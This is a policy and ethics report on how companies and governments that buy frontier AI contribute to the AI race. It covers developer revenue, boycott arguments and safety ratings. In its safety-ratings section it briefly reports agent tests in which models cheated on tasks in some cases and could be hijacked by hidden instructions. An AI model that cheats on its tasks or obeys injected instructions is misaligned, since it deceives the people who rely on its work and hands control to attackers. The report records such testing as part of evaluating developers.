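# The responsibility of companies and governments that buy frontier AI for the race their money supports

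## Who buys frontier AI and how much they pay

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Companies and governments spend tens of billions of dollars a year on access to these models, which they use to write software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. In what is called the AI race, the developers compete to build more capable models before their rivals do. Many people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI consider this race one of the main causes of that risk.

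Their argument starts from risks that developers themselves acknowledge. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that AI could lead to new biological weapons and could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Research to make such systems safe takes time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September 2026 essay that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work (quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But a developer that takes the extra year alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, describes companies that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as each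 release changes which model does a task best. Every developer therefore has a reason to spend less time on safety than it would like the whole industry to spend.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if its rivals do, and that it expects to lose to them unless it succeeds in automating AI research. But on the day the shares began trading, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, promised to pace training and release for "as long as is necessary", whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Some people in the industry think the alarm is overdone. Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* (2026) describes a leaked memo in which Denise Dresser, a senior revenue executive at OpenAI, wrote that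 Anthropic builds its image on fear and restriction.

This report examines whether customers, who supply the money that frontier AI developers compete for, share responsibility for the race and what they should do about it. It covers enterprise buyers, meaning companies, public bodies and other organisations that pay for access to a frontier model. It focuses on harms that may fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Buyers already have every reason to guard against harms to themselves, such as wrong answers or leaks of client files.

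### How the money reaches a developer

Until the autumn of 2026, almost everything outsiders knew about developers' revenue came from leaks and company announcements. On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It then published amendments, the third of which, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 17 November. Anthropic is the main example below because the revenue information given here for other frontier developers is less clear.

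Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token, a fragment of text, that the model reads or writes. Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the top-priced Fable 5.1 costs five times as much. An AI agent that reads through a company's code, edits it and runs tests may call the model many times for a single task, so a bill can grow a great deal even if the number of people using the model stays the same. According to Sacra's summary of the filing, pay-per-use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

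Both individuals and firms buy subscriptions, so that split is not between companies and private persons. Individuals pay $20 to $200 a month. Firms that subscribe pay per seat, and the large-organisation plan adds a charge for use.

Some customers sign a contract with Anthropic directly. Others buy through a cloud marketplace, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells software to firms that already rent its computers. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic (Alba, Torrence and Day, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, 2026). The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through these marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The 2025 share came to about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google.

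Cloud companies keep a good deal of the money customers spend on Anthropic's models in their marketplaces. In 2025 they kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their share appears to have grown since then. Alba and colleagues report that Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Marketplace sales in those six months were roughly $7.8 billion, so if nearly all the fees went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of what customers paid. This matters to a buyer with views about the race because a firm that picks Claude, Anthropic's model, in Google's marketplace also pays Google, which builds a rival frontier model and owns a stake in Anthropic.

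The last way money reaches developers is through other companies' products and services. Software firms build Claude into what they sell, and consultancies bring it to their clients. Sacra reports that Snowflake, a data company, has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic that includes joint sales, and that the accounting firm PwC packages Claude into its work for clients. A law office that pays Spellbook for contract review is indirectly paying whichever developer Spellbook uses at the time, and may never learn when that changes. Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

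### Who the customers are

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 sales came from the United States. Revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure comes from the amended filing covered in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

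In the twelve months to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them paid at least $1 million, and about 250 paid at least $10 million. Financial Express reports that the customers paying at least $100,000 include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and over 30% of the world's 2,000 largest companies.

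These big accounts supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of the year's revenue, by Sacra's figures, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, or roughly $230 each, close to the price of a year's basic subscription. Very few individuals spend $100,000 a year on a chatbot, so 74% is a reasonable minimum for the share that organisations pay. The 40 million smaller customers also include an unknown number of small firms, whose spending would raise that share. Before the filing, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put the enterprise share at about 80%, a figure that came from unaudited internal projections but is consistent with that minimum.

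Anthropic's revenue is concentrated among a few large customers, though less than it was. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer passed 10%, but the five largest together still accounted for about a quarter of revenue, or over $8 billion. Their share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter.

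Much of Anthropic's revenue growth has come from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends roughly $900, after allowing for those who cut back or left. Under pay-per-use pricing, much of that rise needs no new decision by management, because the bill grows as staff find more uses for the model. A board that wants to know how much its company contributes to the race would therefore need to check actual spending as well as the contract it approved.

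Anthropic estimated that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue over nine months, which works out to around $2 billion.

OpenAI relies more on the general public. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Enterprise customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in April, and CNBC, describing an investor meeting, reported that they had overtaken consumers by August. These figures are second-hand and lack the definitions a filing would include, so it's unclear, for example, how OpenAI classes a freelancer with a business subscription. Adoption data suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are close in business customers. Clubic reports that among some 50,000 American firms tracked by the payments company Ramp, 35.2% of those paying for AI paid OpenAI in the spring and 30.6% paid Anthropic.

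OpenAI expects to book about $35 billion for 2026. If organisations pay 40–50% of that, they pay $14–17.5 billion. Adding Anthropic's $26.1 billion from large accounts brings the total to more than $40 billion for just two developers. This estimate is rough, and its second digit is unreliable, because the periods differ by a few months and the accounting also differs, as discussed below.

Total revenue doesn't show how much buyers pay Google, Microsoft or Elon Musk's xAI for frontier AI, because each sells it as part of a larger business. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine, office software and phones, so a firm that renews its office software may help pay for a frontier model without anyone having decided to buy one. Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as its own products, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose main business is rockets.

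Governments also buy frontier AI, as Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over the terms of military use shows. But the breakdowns of Anthropic's revenue by account size, pricing and sales route don't separate governments from companies. The 74% of revenue from large accounts therefore combines public and private money in unknown proportion.

### Run rates and other reasons for caution

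Many of the figures in the news are run rates, which scale the revenue of a recent month or quarter up to a full year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic counts monthly subscriptions separately and multiplies those by 12. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far higher than its revenue for the year. For example, if monthly sales climb in equal steps and reach $1 billion in December, the December run rate is $12 billion, but the company has booked only $6.5 billion over the year.

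Booked revenue can be about half the run rate. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, compares Anthropic's booked revenue of about $4.6 billion for 2025 with the run rate above $9 billion that the company was announcing at the time. OpenAI's expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026 is half the run rate of about $70 billion that it hopes to reach by December. Some press reports had said that OpenAI was already at $70 billion, but in October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. An argument about what buyers have paid should use booked revenue. Run rates are better for showing how fast payments are growing, though they assume that customers who pay by use will keep using as much.

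The two companies also count marketplace sales differently. Anthropic regards itself as the seller and the cloud company as a channel, so it books the whole price as revenue (gross accounting) and lists the fee as a cost. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller when a customer buys through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and books only its own share (net accounting). Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, puts that share at 20 cents in the dollar. On its other sales OpenAI books the full amount and then hands 20% to Microsoft. American accounting rules allow both methods. Here is what becomes of a buyer's dollar on each route, with OpenAI's terms as of spring 2026:

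| The buyer pays $1 for | Developer books | Developer keeps after partner fees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, direct from Anthropic | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude, through a cloud marketplace (2025) | $1.00 | about $0.84 |
| Claude, through a cloud marketplace (first half of 2026) | $1.00 | about $0.65 or more |
| OpenAI's models, direct from OpenAI | $1.00 | about $0.80 |
| OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's Azure | $0.20 | $0.20 |

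Dresser's memo claimed that gross accounting inflated Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion by about $8 billion, or 27%. The later filing suggests a smaller effect, since subtracting $2.7 billion in partner fees from first-half revenue of $16.29 billion would lower it by about 17%. Albergotti also gives a figure of up to $8 billion, but for the amount that gross accounting would add to OpenAI's run rate. According to 董, investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis gave up because they lacked information.

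Resale also obscures how many companies pay for frontier AI. When a software firm collects $100 from its clients and spends $30 of it on a model, the developer records $30 from a single customer, though a thousand companies may be using the model through that firm. If any of Anthropic's five largest accounts are resellers of this sort, its revenue comes from many more buyers than the concentration figures reflect, and most of those buyers have no contract with Anthropic to renegotiate or cancel.

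An enterprise buyer that takes the race seriously could refuse to buy from any frontier developer, on the ground that revenue to any of them helps fund the race. It could buy from the developer with the best safety practice, to help the more careful company win. It could buy only from developers that accept safety conditions in the contract. Or it could hold that competition with other businesses excuses its purchases, because a company that gives up tools its rivals use will lose business without slowing the race.

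## The case for withholding money from every frontier developer

Some consumers refuse sweatshop clothing or factory-farmed meat because they object to how companies produce them. The case for refusing frontier AI works the same way. It has three premises:

1. Frontier developers make their models by imposing a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Buying a model supports or rewards a developer for imposing that risk.
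3. Nobody should support or reward such conduct without a strong reason.

An organisation that accepts all three and has no strong reason to buy should pay none of the developers. Good safety practice doesn't exempt a developer, because even the most careful one is building more capable models and giving its rivals a reason to hurry.

Some of the evidence for the first premise comes from the developers and their staff, including the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. *The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that the researcher Joe Carlsmith said on joining Anthropic that the technology such companies are building has a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. On consent, *AI is not inevitable*, by the campaign group Evitable, cites polls in which most people say they don't want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This evidence is weakened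 by the fact that a person can oppose superintelligence and still welcome a coding assistant. People who withhold their money would answer that sales of the coding assistant help pay for more capable systems.

The premise holds only if the risk is wrongful as well as large. Carlsmith took the job despite his estimate, and someone in his position might think a careful company is right to work at the frontier if less careful ones will get there anyway. If that view is correct, the company's customers aren't supporting a wrong. People who favor withholding money reply that a company can't justify endangering strangers by pointing to others who would do the same.

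### What connects the buyer to the wrong

Even if developers act wrongly, it doesn't follow that their customers do. In *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, Budolfson gives the example of a coffee shop whose managers force badly paid staff to work on Thanksgiving. The staff will work that day whether or not a particular customer comes in, and one sale won't change the managers' plans for next year. To show that buying a coffee there is wrong, a critic has to explain what connects the customer to the managers' conduct.

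One possible reason buyers share responsibility for the race is that their money speeds it up. A payment may let a developer train its next model sooner, or persuade it that doing so will be profitable. This argument fails if a single purchase makes no difference, but that is much less obvious for a company spending millions on AI than for someone buying a coffee.

Buyers can also share responsibility for the race by taking part in it, even if it would continue without their money. If ten people push a car off a cliff and nine would have been enough, the tenth has still helped to push it. Budolfson describes a similar argument about a coffee shop, in which the customer cooperates with the managers' plan even if the plan would succeed anyway. Developers plan to sell their models, and an enterprise buyer cooperates with that plan by buying them. Some buyers do more, such as PwC, which packages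 Claude into its work for clients.

Budolfson objects that if taking part in a wrong made a purchase wrong, almost nothing would be left to buy, since even breakfast cereal depends on an energy system that harms people. Someone who refuses to buy frontier AI can answer that people have a strong reason to buy food, which the third premise allows for. The products also differ, because a cereal company could switch to clean energy and sell the same cereal, whereas a frontier developer sells capability, and the growth of capability creates the danger. This answer is more convincing for a developer's most powerful model than for a cheap one that sorts invoices.

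The last possible connection is that buyers benefit from the wrong, since a firm that uses Claude gains from work that put other people at risk. But gaining from a wrong isn't always wrong, as Budolfson shows with a couple who meet only because of a terrorist attack and do nothing wrong by staying together. Nobody carried out the attack for the couple's sake, while developers build models to sell them. But relying on that difference returns the argument to whether buyers support the wrong or take part in it. Benefit is also a poor reason for withholding money, because a company gains just as much from a free account, or from a contractor who uses Claude without mentioning it.

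Budolfson adds that a customer could cancel an unfair benefit by leaving the coffee shop's staff a large enough tip. The nearest equivalent for AI is a donation to safety work. A commenter in *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reckoned that giving $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, would more than offset a subscription of $20 a month. At that ratio of 1 to 24, Anthropic's average large customer, which pays about $2.2 million a year, would need to give about $92,000 a year. When another user questioned the ratio, the commenter admitted not having thought about it much, and suggested comparing the percentage that each payment adds to spending on safety and on capabilities. A large enough donation might answer the objection about effects, but not the one about taking part, since the firm would still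 be taking part.

If one purchase changes nothing, a duty to refuse has to rest mainly on the buyer's taking part in the race. Budolfson accepts that some consumption is wrong even when it makes no difference to anyone (his example is child pornography that a viewer downloads free), so showing that a purchase has no effect doesn't prove it acceptable. He sees no comparable fault in buying the coffee. Whether paying for AI involves such a fault depends on how closely the buyer is involved, and a company that resells a developer's models to its own clients is more involved than one whose office software happens to include them.

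### Duties that buyers share

The philosophers Iris Marion Young and Waheed Hussain start from what buyers owe as members of a large group. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) uses the clothing trade as her example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought through an importer, which passed its orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. At each stage, firms could say that competition left them little choice. The usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, is to find someone whose voluntary act caused the harm. That model suits a factory boss who beats workers, but it is little help in deciding what responsibility falls on the shopper who buys the clothes.

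Young adds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. She calls this the social connection model. Blaming the worst offenders doesn't excuse the rest. She uses the model to question practices that people regard as normal, and it mainly concerns the future. Those with more power to change the system bear more of this responsibility, and people can meet it only by acting together.

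Much of Young's account fits the AI race. Developers say that rivals force their pace, and many of their customers could say the same about adopting AI. The normal practice would be for a well-run company to adopt the most capable tool as soon as it comes out. The fit isn't perfect, because Young has in mind systems that hold some people down while others gain, whereas an AI catastrophe could also kill the developers and their customers. But she allows that victims can share responsibility.

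Young's model doesn't depend on the effect of a single purchase, so the objection that one buyer changes nothing doesn't defeat it. But the model gives only limited support to refusing to buy. Young says that one shopper's refusal won't improve a sweatshop, and *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes the model as a response to consumers who felt responsible although they did nothing morally wrong by buying clothes. On her account, a company may meet its responsibility by organising other customers to press for regulation, even while it keeps paying, but quietly cancelling its contract isn't enough. The city of Milwaukee, one of her examples of a bulk buyer, kept buying clothes for its staff but required manufacturers to meet labour standards.

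Hussain believes that consumers as a group have a real moral duty to monitor economic activity and adjust what they buy, according to a passage quoted in *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2017). In another paper he limits how they may do this, because people who use their buying power to change others' behaviour are doing something like making law without having been elected. Fink and Schubert list his six conditions in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. Buyers must leave everyone's basic liberties intact, pursue a reasonable idea of the common good, and act only where the democratic process hasn't already dealt with the issue. They must also decide in a representative and deliberative way, produce arguments that could support future legislation, and try to raise public awareness of the issue.

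Hussain's conditions apply to a company that refuses AI to slow the race, but not to one that only wants to avoid complicity. A decision by the first company's board alone would hardly count as representative. But Hussain exempts people who buy on price and quality, because markets need them to. Fink and Schubert object that a buyer could then escape the conditions simply by becoming selfish, and that ordinary purchases also reshape society. Their objection seems right for AI. If a bank can adopt Claude across its business without consulting the public, it's hard to see why it would need to consult them before declining to. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, also defend the use of market pressure against wrongful conduct, including threats to stop buying.

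### Who refuses, and what refusal can achieve

Some people refuse to pay any developer for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. In *Against Vibes Part 2*, written in March 2026, the computer scientist William Bowman says he largely declines to pay for generative models and had spent $10 on experiments. He objects to the industry's power over workers and the public. He doubts that subscriptions add to that power, because he thinks investors' money and debt keep the industry going. Anthropic's revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 weakens that argument, though its costs matter too. Bowman still refuses to pay because a boycott can start conversations and change minds. He uses some commercial models for free to understand them and teach others.

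In *Boycott AI*, Sardina also tells readers to avoid all the chatbots, citing lost jobs, low-quality output and misinformation. Sardina's list mainly targets companies that adopt AI, so an enterprise buyer may be boycotted itself.

Many people who fear catastrophe withhold money from one developer and pay another. Several users in the forum thread *Boycott OpenAI* cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude. QuitGPT, a larger campaign, also encourages people to explore alternatives, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign group PauseAI wants to stop the race, but its main method is to build a social movement that makes government action more likely to succeed, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A member could support that aim while still subscribing to ChatGPT.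 It's unclear whether any company or public body has refused to buy from any frontier developer at all because of the risk of catastrophe.

A refusal to buy can hurt a developer beyond the lost sale. The textbook chapter *Business response to ethical consumerism* notes that boycotts can damage a company's reputation and impose indirect costs. A commenter in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* guesses that subscriptions are worth most to a developer as proof of growth and of customers' willingness to pay. The commenter was discussing individuals paying $20 a month, but the guess seems at least as plausible for large customers, whose numbers Anthropic reported to investors. If so, a company that refuses to buy should publicly explain why, because a quiet cancellation looks the same as a budget cut.

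Publicity may still achieve little against a whole industry. Ciriello, in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, recalls that the boycott of Nestlé in the 1970s changed how infant formula was marketed but left the unequal global food system in place. A campaign against AI could win a new safety policy from one developer while the race went on. The Guardian's pro-boycott opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT* argues that the great boycotts of the past worked because anyone could easily switch to another brand of coffee or beer. Buyers who refuse every frontier developer lose that advantage, unless older or freely downloadable models can do the work.

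An essay in Ethics & International Affairs argues that consumers can rarely tell which products are cleaner, so a well-meant switch may do more harm. A company that refuses every developer avoids this problem because it doesn't have to rank their safety practices. The essay also cites some evidence that people who believe they've just made an ethical purchase become less likely to donate to good causes. Companies may not behave the same way, but a board that has given up AI could easily feel it has done its share and need not press for regulation.

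### The costs of leaving

If only buyers who worry about safety leave, the customers who remain will be those who care less about it. Suppose a developer has 100 equal customers, and ten of them ask hard questions about its safety tests. If those ten leave, the developer loses a tenth of its revenue and all the customers who were asking those questions. The most careful developer may suffer most, since customers who worry about safety are the most likely to have chosen it.

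Some campaigners reply that there was little influence to lose. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a PauseAI campaigner accuses people who work with AI companies of complicity and rejects the idea that they can steer the companies from inside. The accusation concerns insiders, and customers have an advantage over them because they can stop paying. The objection that leaving gives up influence therefore has force only if customers use that power, and a company that has never asked its supplier about catastrophic risk has no influence to give up.

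Refusers also lose direct knowledge of what the models can do, which makes it harder to advise a government or notice a new danger. Bowman answers that they can use the models free or for a few dollars. That is enough to learn about a chatbot, but a company learns what AI agents do in a large organisation mostly by putting them to work in one. It could keep a small account for testing, at a tiny fraction of the cost of full use. However, people who warn of catastrophe may be easier to believe if they aren't paying for the technology they warn about.

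The most serious drawback of withholding money is that refusers would give up useful work. A hospital might find a diagnosis sooner with a frontier model, and a bank's security team might need one to defend against attackers who already have one. The third premise permits purchases for a strong reason, so refusers can make exceptions for these cases. They can't make an exception for every purchase that saves money, because nearly every enterprise buyer could then claim it. One workable rule would allow a purchase only if it prevents serious harm and no safer tool would do. Under that rule, the bank could buy the model for its security team but not for its marketing department.

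## The case for buying from the developer with the best safety practice

Once a bank has decided to buy a frontier model for its security team, it still has to choose a developer. Many other organisations will buy one for everyday work, whatever critics of the race advise. The case for choosing the most careful developer has four steps:

1. Most organisations will buy a frontier model from someone.
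2. Developers differ in how carefully they test and control their models, and buyers can tell which is the most careful.
3. Money that moves to the most careful developer rewards its care and gives it more weight when governments and the industry set safety norms.
4. Rivals that lose customers over safety will copy the practices that won those customers.

This argument compares one seller with another, so it can't show that buying is better than not buying. A firm that moves $1 million from one developer to another doesn't change the industry's total revenue, whereas a firm that buys its first model increases it. The argument therefore gives a better reason to switch existing spending than to start spending.

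Anthropic has long hoped for the copying in step 4, which it describes as a "race to the top" in which developers have reasons to improve rather than weaken their safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic sells the models that this argument currently favours, so its account is partly a sales pitch. Buyers should be equally wary when OpenAI or Google describes how careful it is.

### How a buyer could tell who is safest

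One outside guide is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, covering 37 indicators such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and military use. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

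A second rating comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the safety frameworks of twelve companies. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may consider" pausing, scored lower than a firm commitment.

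These are the results for five companies that appear in both ratings:

| Developer | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Existential safety grade, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 21% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% |

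Both ratings put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of these five. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own focus on written commitments, which are more explicit in Meta's framework. The agreement at the top counts for less because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains.

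A buyer worried about catastrophe should check the grades for each domain as well as the overall grade. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans, makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, and Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in it. Both also got a C+ for risk assessment, though OpenAI scored slightly higher. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from governance, openness and its record on current harms.

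Neither group of raters could inspect what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how well models are protected from theft because companies rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised, not whether they kept those promises or whether the procedures would work. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

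None of the institute's 37 indicators measures how fast a company is advancing capabilities, which is what a buyer worried about the race most needs to know. The institute also has views of its own. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, founded the campaign group Evitable, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A buyer who disagrees with that call might reasonably give the indicator no weight.

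Other measures put different developers first. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The start-up Gray Swan tests how models behave when they act as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in these tests OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, against 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. Google's newest models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions.

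These results help a buyer choose a reliable product, but a company can sell well-behaved models while taking large risks in developing the next generation. A company with good safety practices can also sell a model that behaves badly, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the institute's grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

The ratings are good enough to rule out xAI, but not to settle the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between 2.66 and 2.28 reflects broad agreement or one or two strong opinions. Recent conduct may be a better guide. In late September, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Within a week of that release, OpenAI had halted the planned release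 of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. A buyer who relied on the July grades would have expected the opposite. But one halted release is too little to establish a record, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

Buyers can also look at who has the power to stop a release, which is easier to check than a general claim to take safety seriously. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its safety advisory group. The institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

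Some of the money a buyer spends on Anthropic's models may still go to other companies. Buying directly avoids the fee that a cloud marketplace keeps, but Anthropic also rents computers from Google, which ranks below it in both ratings.

### What QuitGPT achieved

In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign asked people to leave ChatGPT. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman backed it in a LinkedIn post, arguing that successful boycotts choose a single target that is vulnerable and symbolically powerful. His example was the Montgomery bus boycott of the 1950s, which targeted one city's bus company rather than segregation as a whole.

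Bregman thought OpenAI met both conditions. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. OpenAI had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the American immigration agency used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT. A political fund linked to the company was attacking politicians who tried to regulate AI. Bregman also thought OpenAI looked fragile because it was losing money and its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year. Users could switch within seconds to products he considered at least as good.

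A single example is weak evidence for a general rule about boycotts. Montgomery's buses also stayed segregated until the Supreme Court ruled against the city, so even in that case it's hard to separate the boycott's effect from the lawsuit's. Bregman's judgement that OpenAI was fragile now looks wrong, since ChatGPT still had more than a billion weekly users in August.

Bregman's post put the number of participants at over 700,000. The campaign's website soon showed 1.2 million, and its later claims ranged from 1.5 million to 2.5 million. These totals apparently include everyone who ticked at least one of several boxes on the site. Only one box was for people who had cancelled a subscription, so the count could include people who had never paid OpenAI.

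If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, less than 2% of the $35 billion it expects to book for 2026. About 270 companies that each spend $2.2 million a year, the average for Anthropic's large customers, could move the same amount.

Press reports at the time also described a jump in uninstalls of the ChatGPT app. Claude climbed Apple's App Store rankings in the same period, and OpenAI amended its contract with the Pentagon. Bregman's supporters could reasonably claim some credit, since the campaign gave people a reason to switch and prompted them to do it then. But Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the publicity from that would have brought Claude new users even without a boycott.

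Uninstalls and downloads are also poor measures of how much money a developer loses or gains. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and most people who download a chatbot use the free version. When a free user leaves, OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions, although a fall in user numbers may worry its investors.

The amended contract is the most substantial change that anyone could credit to QuitGPT, but its cause is also the hardest to establish. OpenAI had reasons to respond to employees, journalists and politicians as well as to customers, and the order of events doesn't show how much each group influenced the decision. Even if the boycott did win the amendment, the new terms covered military use and didn't change how OpenAI tests its models or how fast it builds them.

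QuitGPT also differed from the strategy of rewarding the most careful developer because it told people which company to leave but not which one to switch to. A person who swapped ChatGPT for xAI's Grok moved from a developer graded C to one graded F. An enterprise buyer that wants to reward care has to choose its new supplier as deliberately as it chooses which one to leave.

### Whether rivals copy care

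Safety frameworks spread after Anthropic published one. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Twelve developers now have such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

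Governments deserve part of the credit, because many of these developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six others that made the same promise hadn't kept it at the time of Stelling and colleagues' study. There is also little sign that any of the twelve acted because customers had left for a more careful rival, which is how step 4 is supposed to work.

A clearer case of copying came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. By 19 November OpenAI had acted on the pledge to some extent, since Zvi refers in *AI #195* to its new "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI had matched a specific and inconvenient commitment within about two months. Altman may have wanted to reassure governments or staff rather than customers, but a buyer who had helped Anthropic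 grow could argue that nobody would have felt the need to match a small company.

Most good practice has not spread in this way. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion, while the median company scored 18%. Copying a rival's published policy takes little effort, so such a large gap suggests that developers feel little pressure to do it.

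Developers have also weakened their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic turned some safeguards it had required of itself into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

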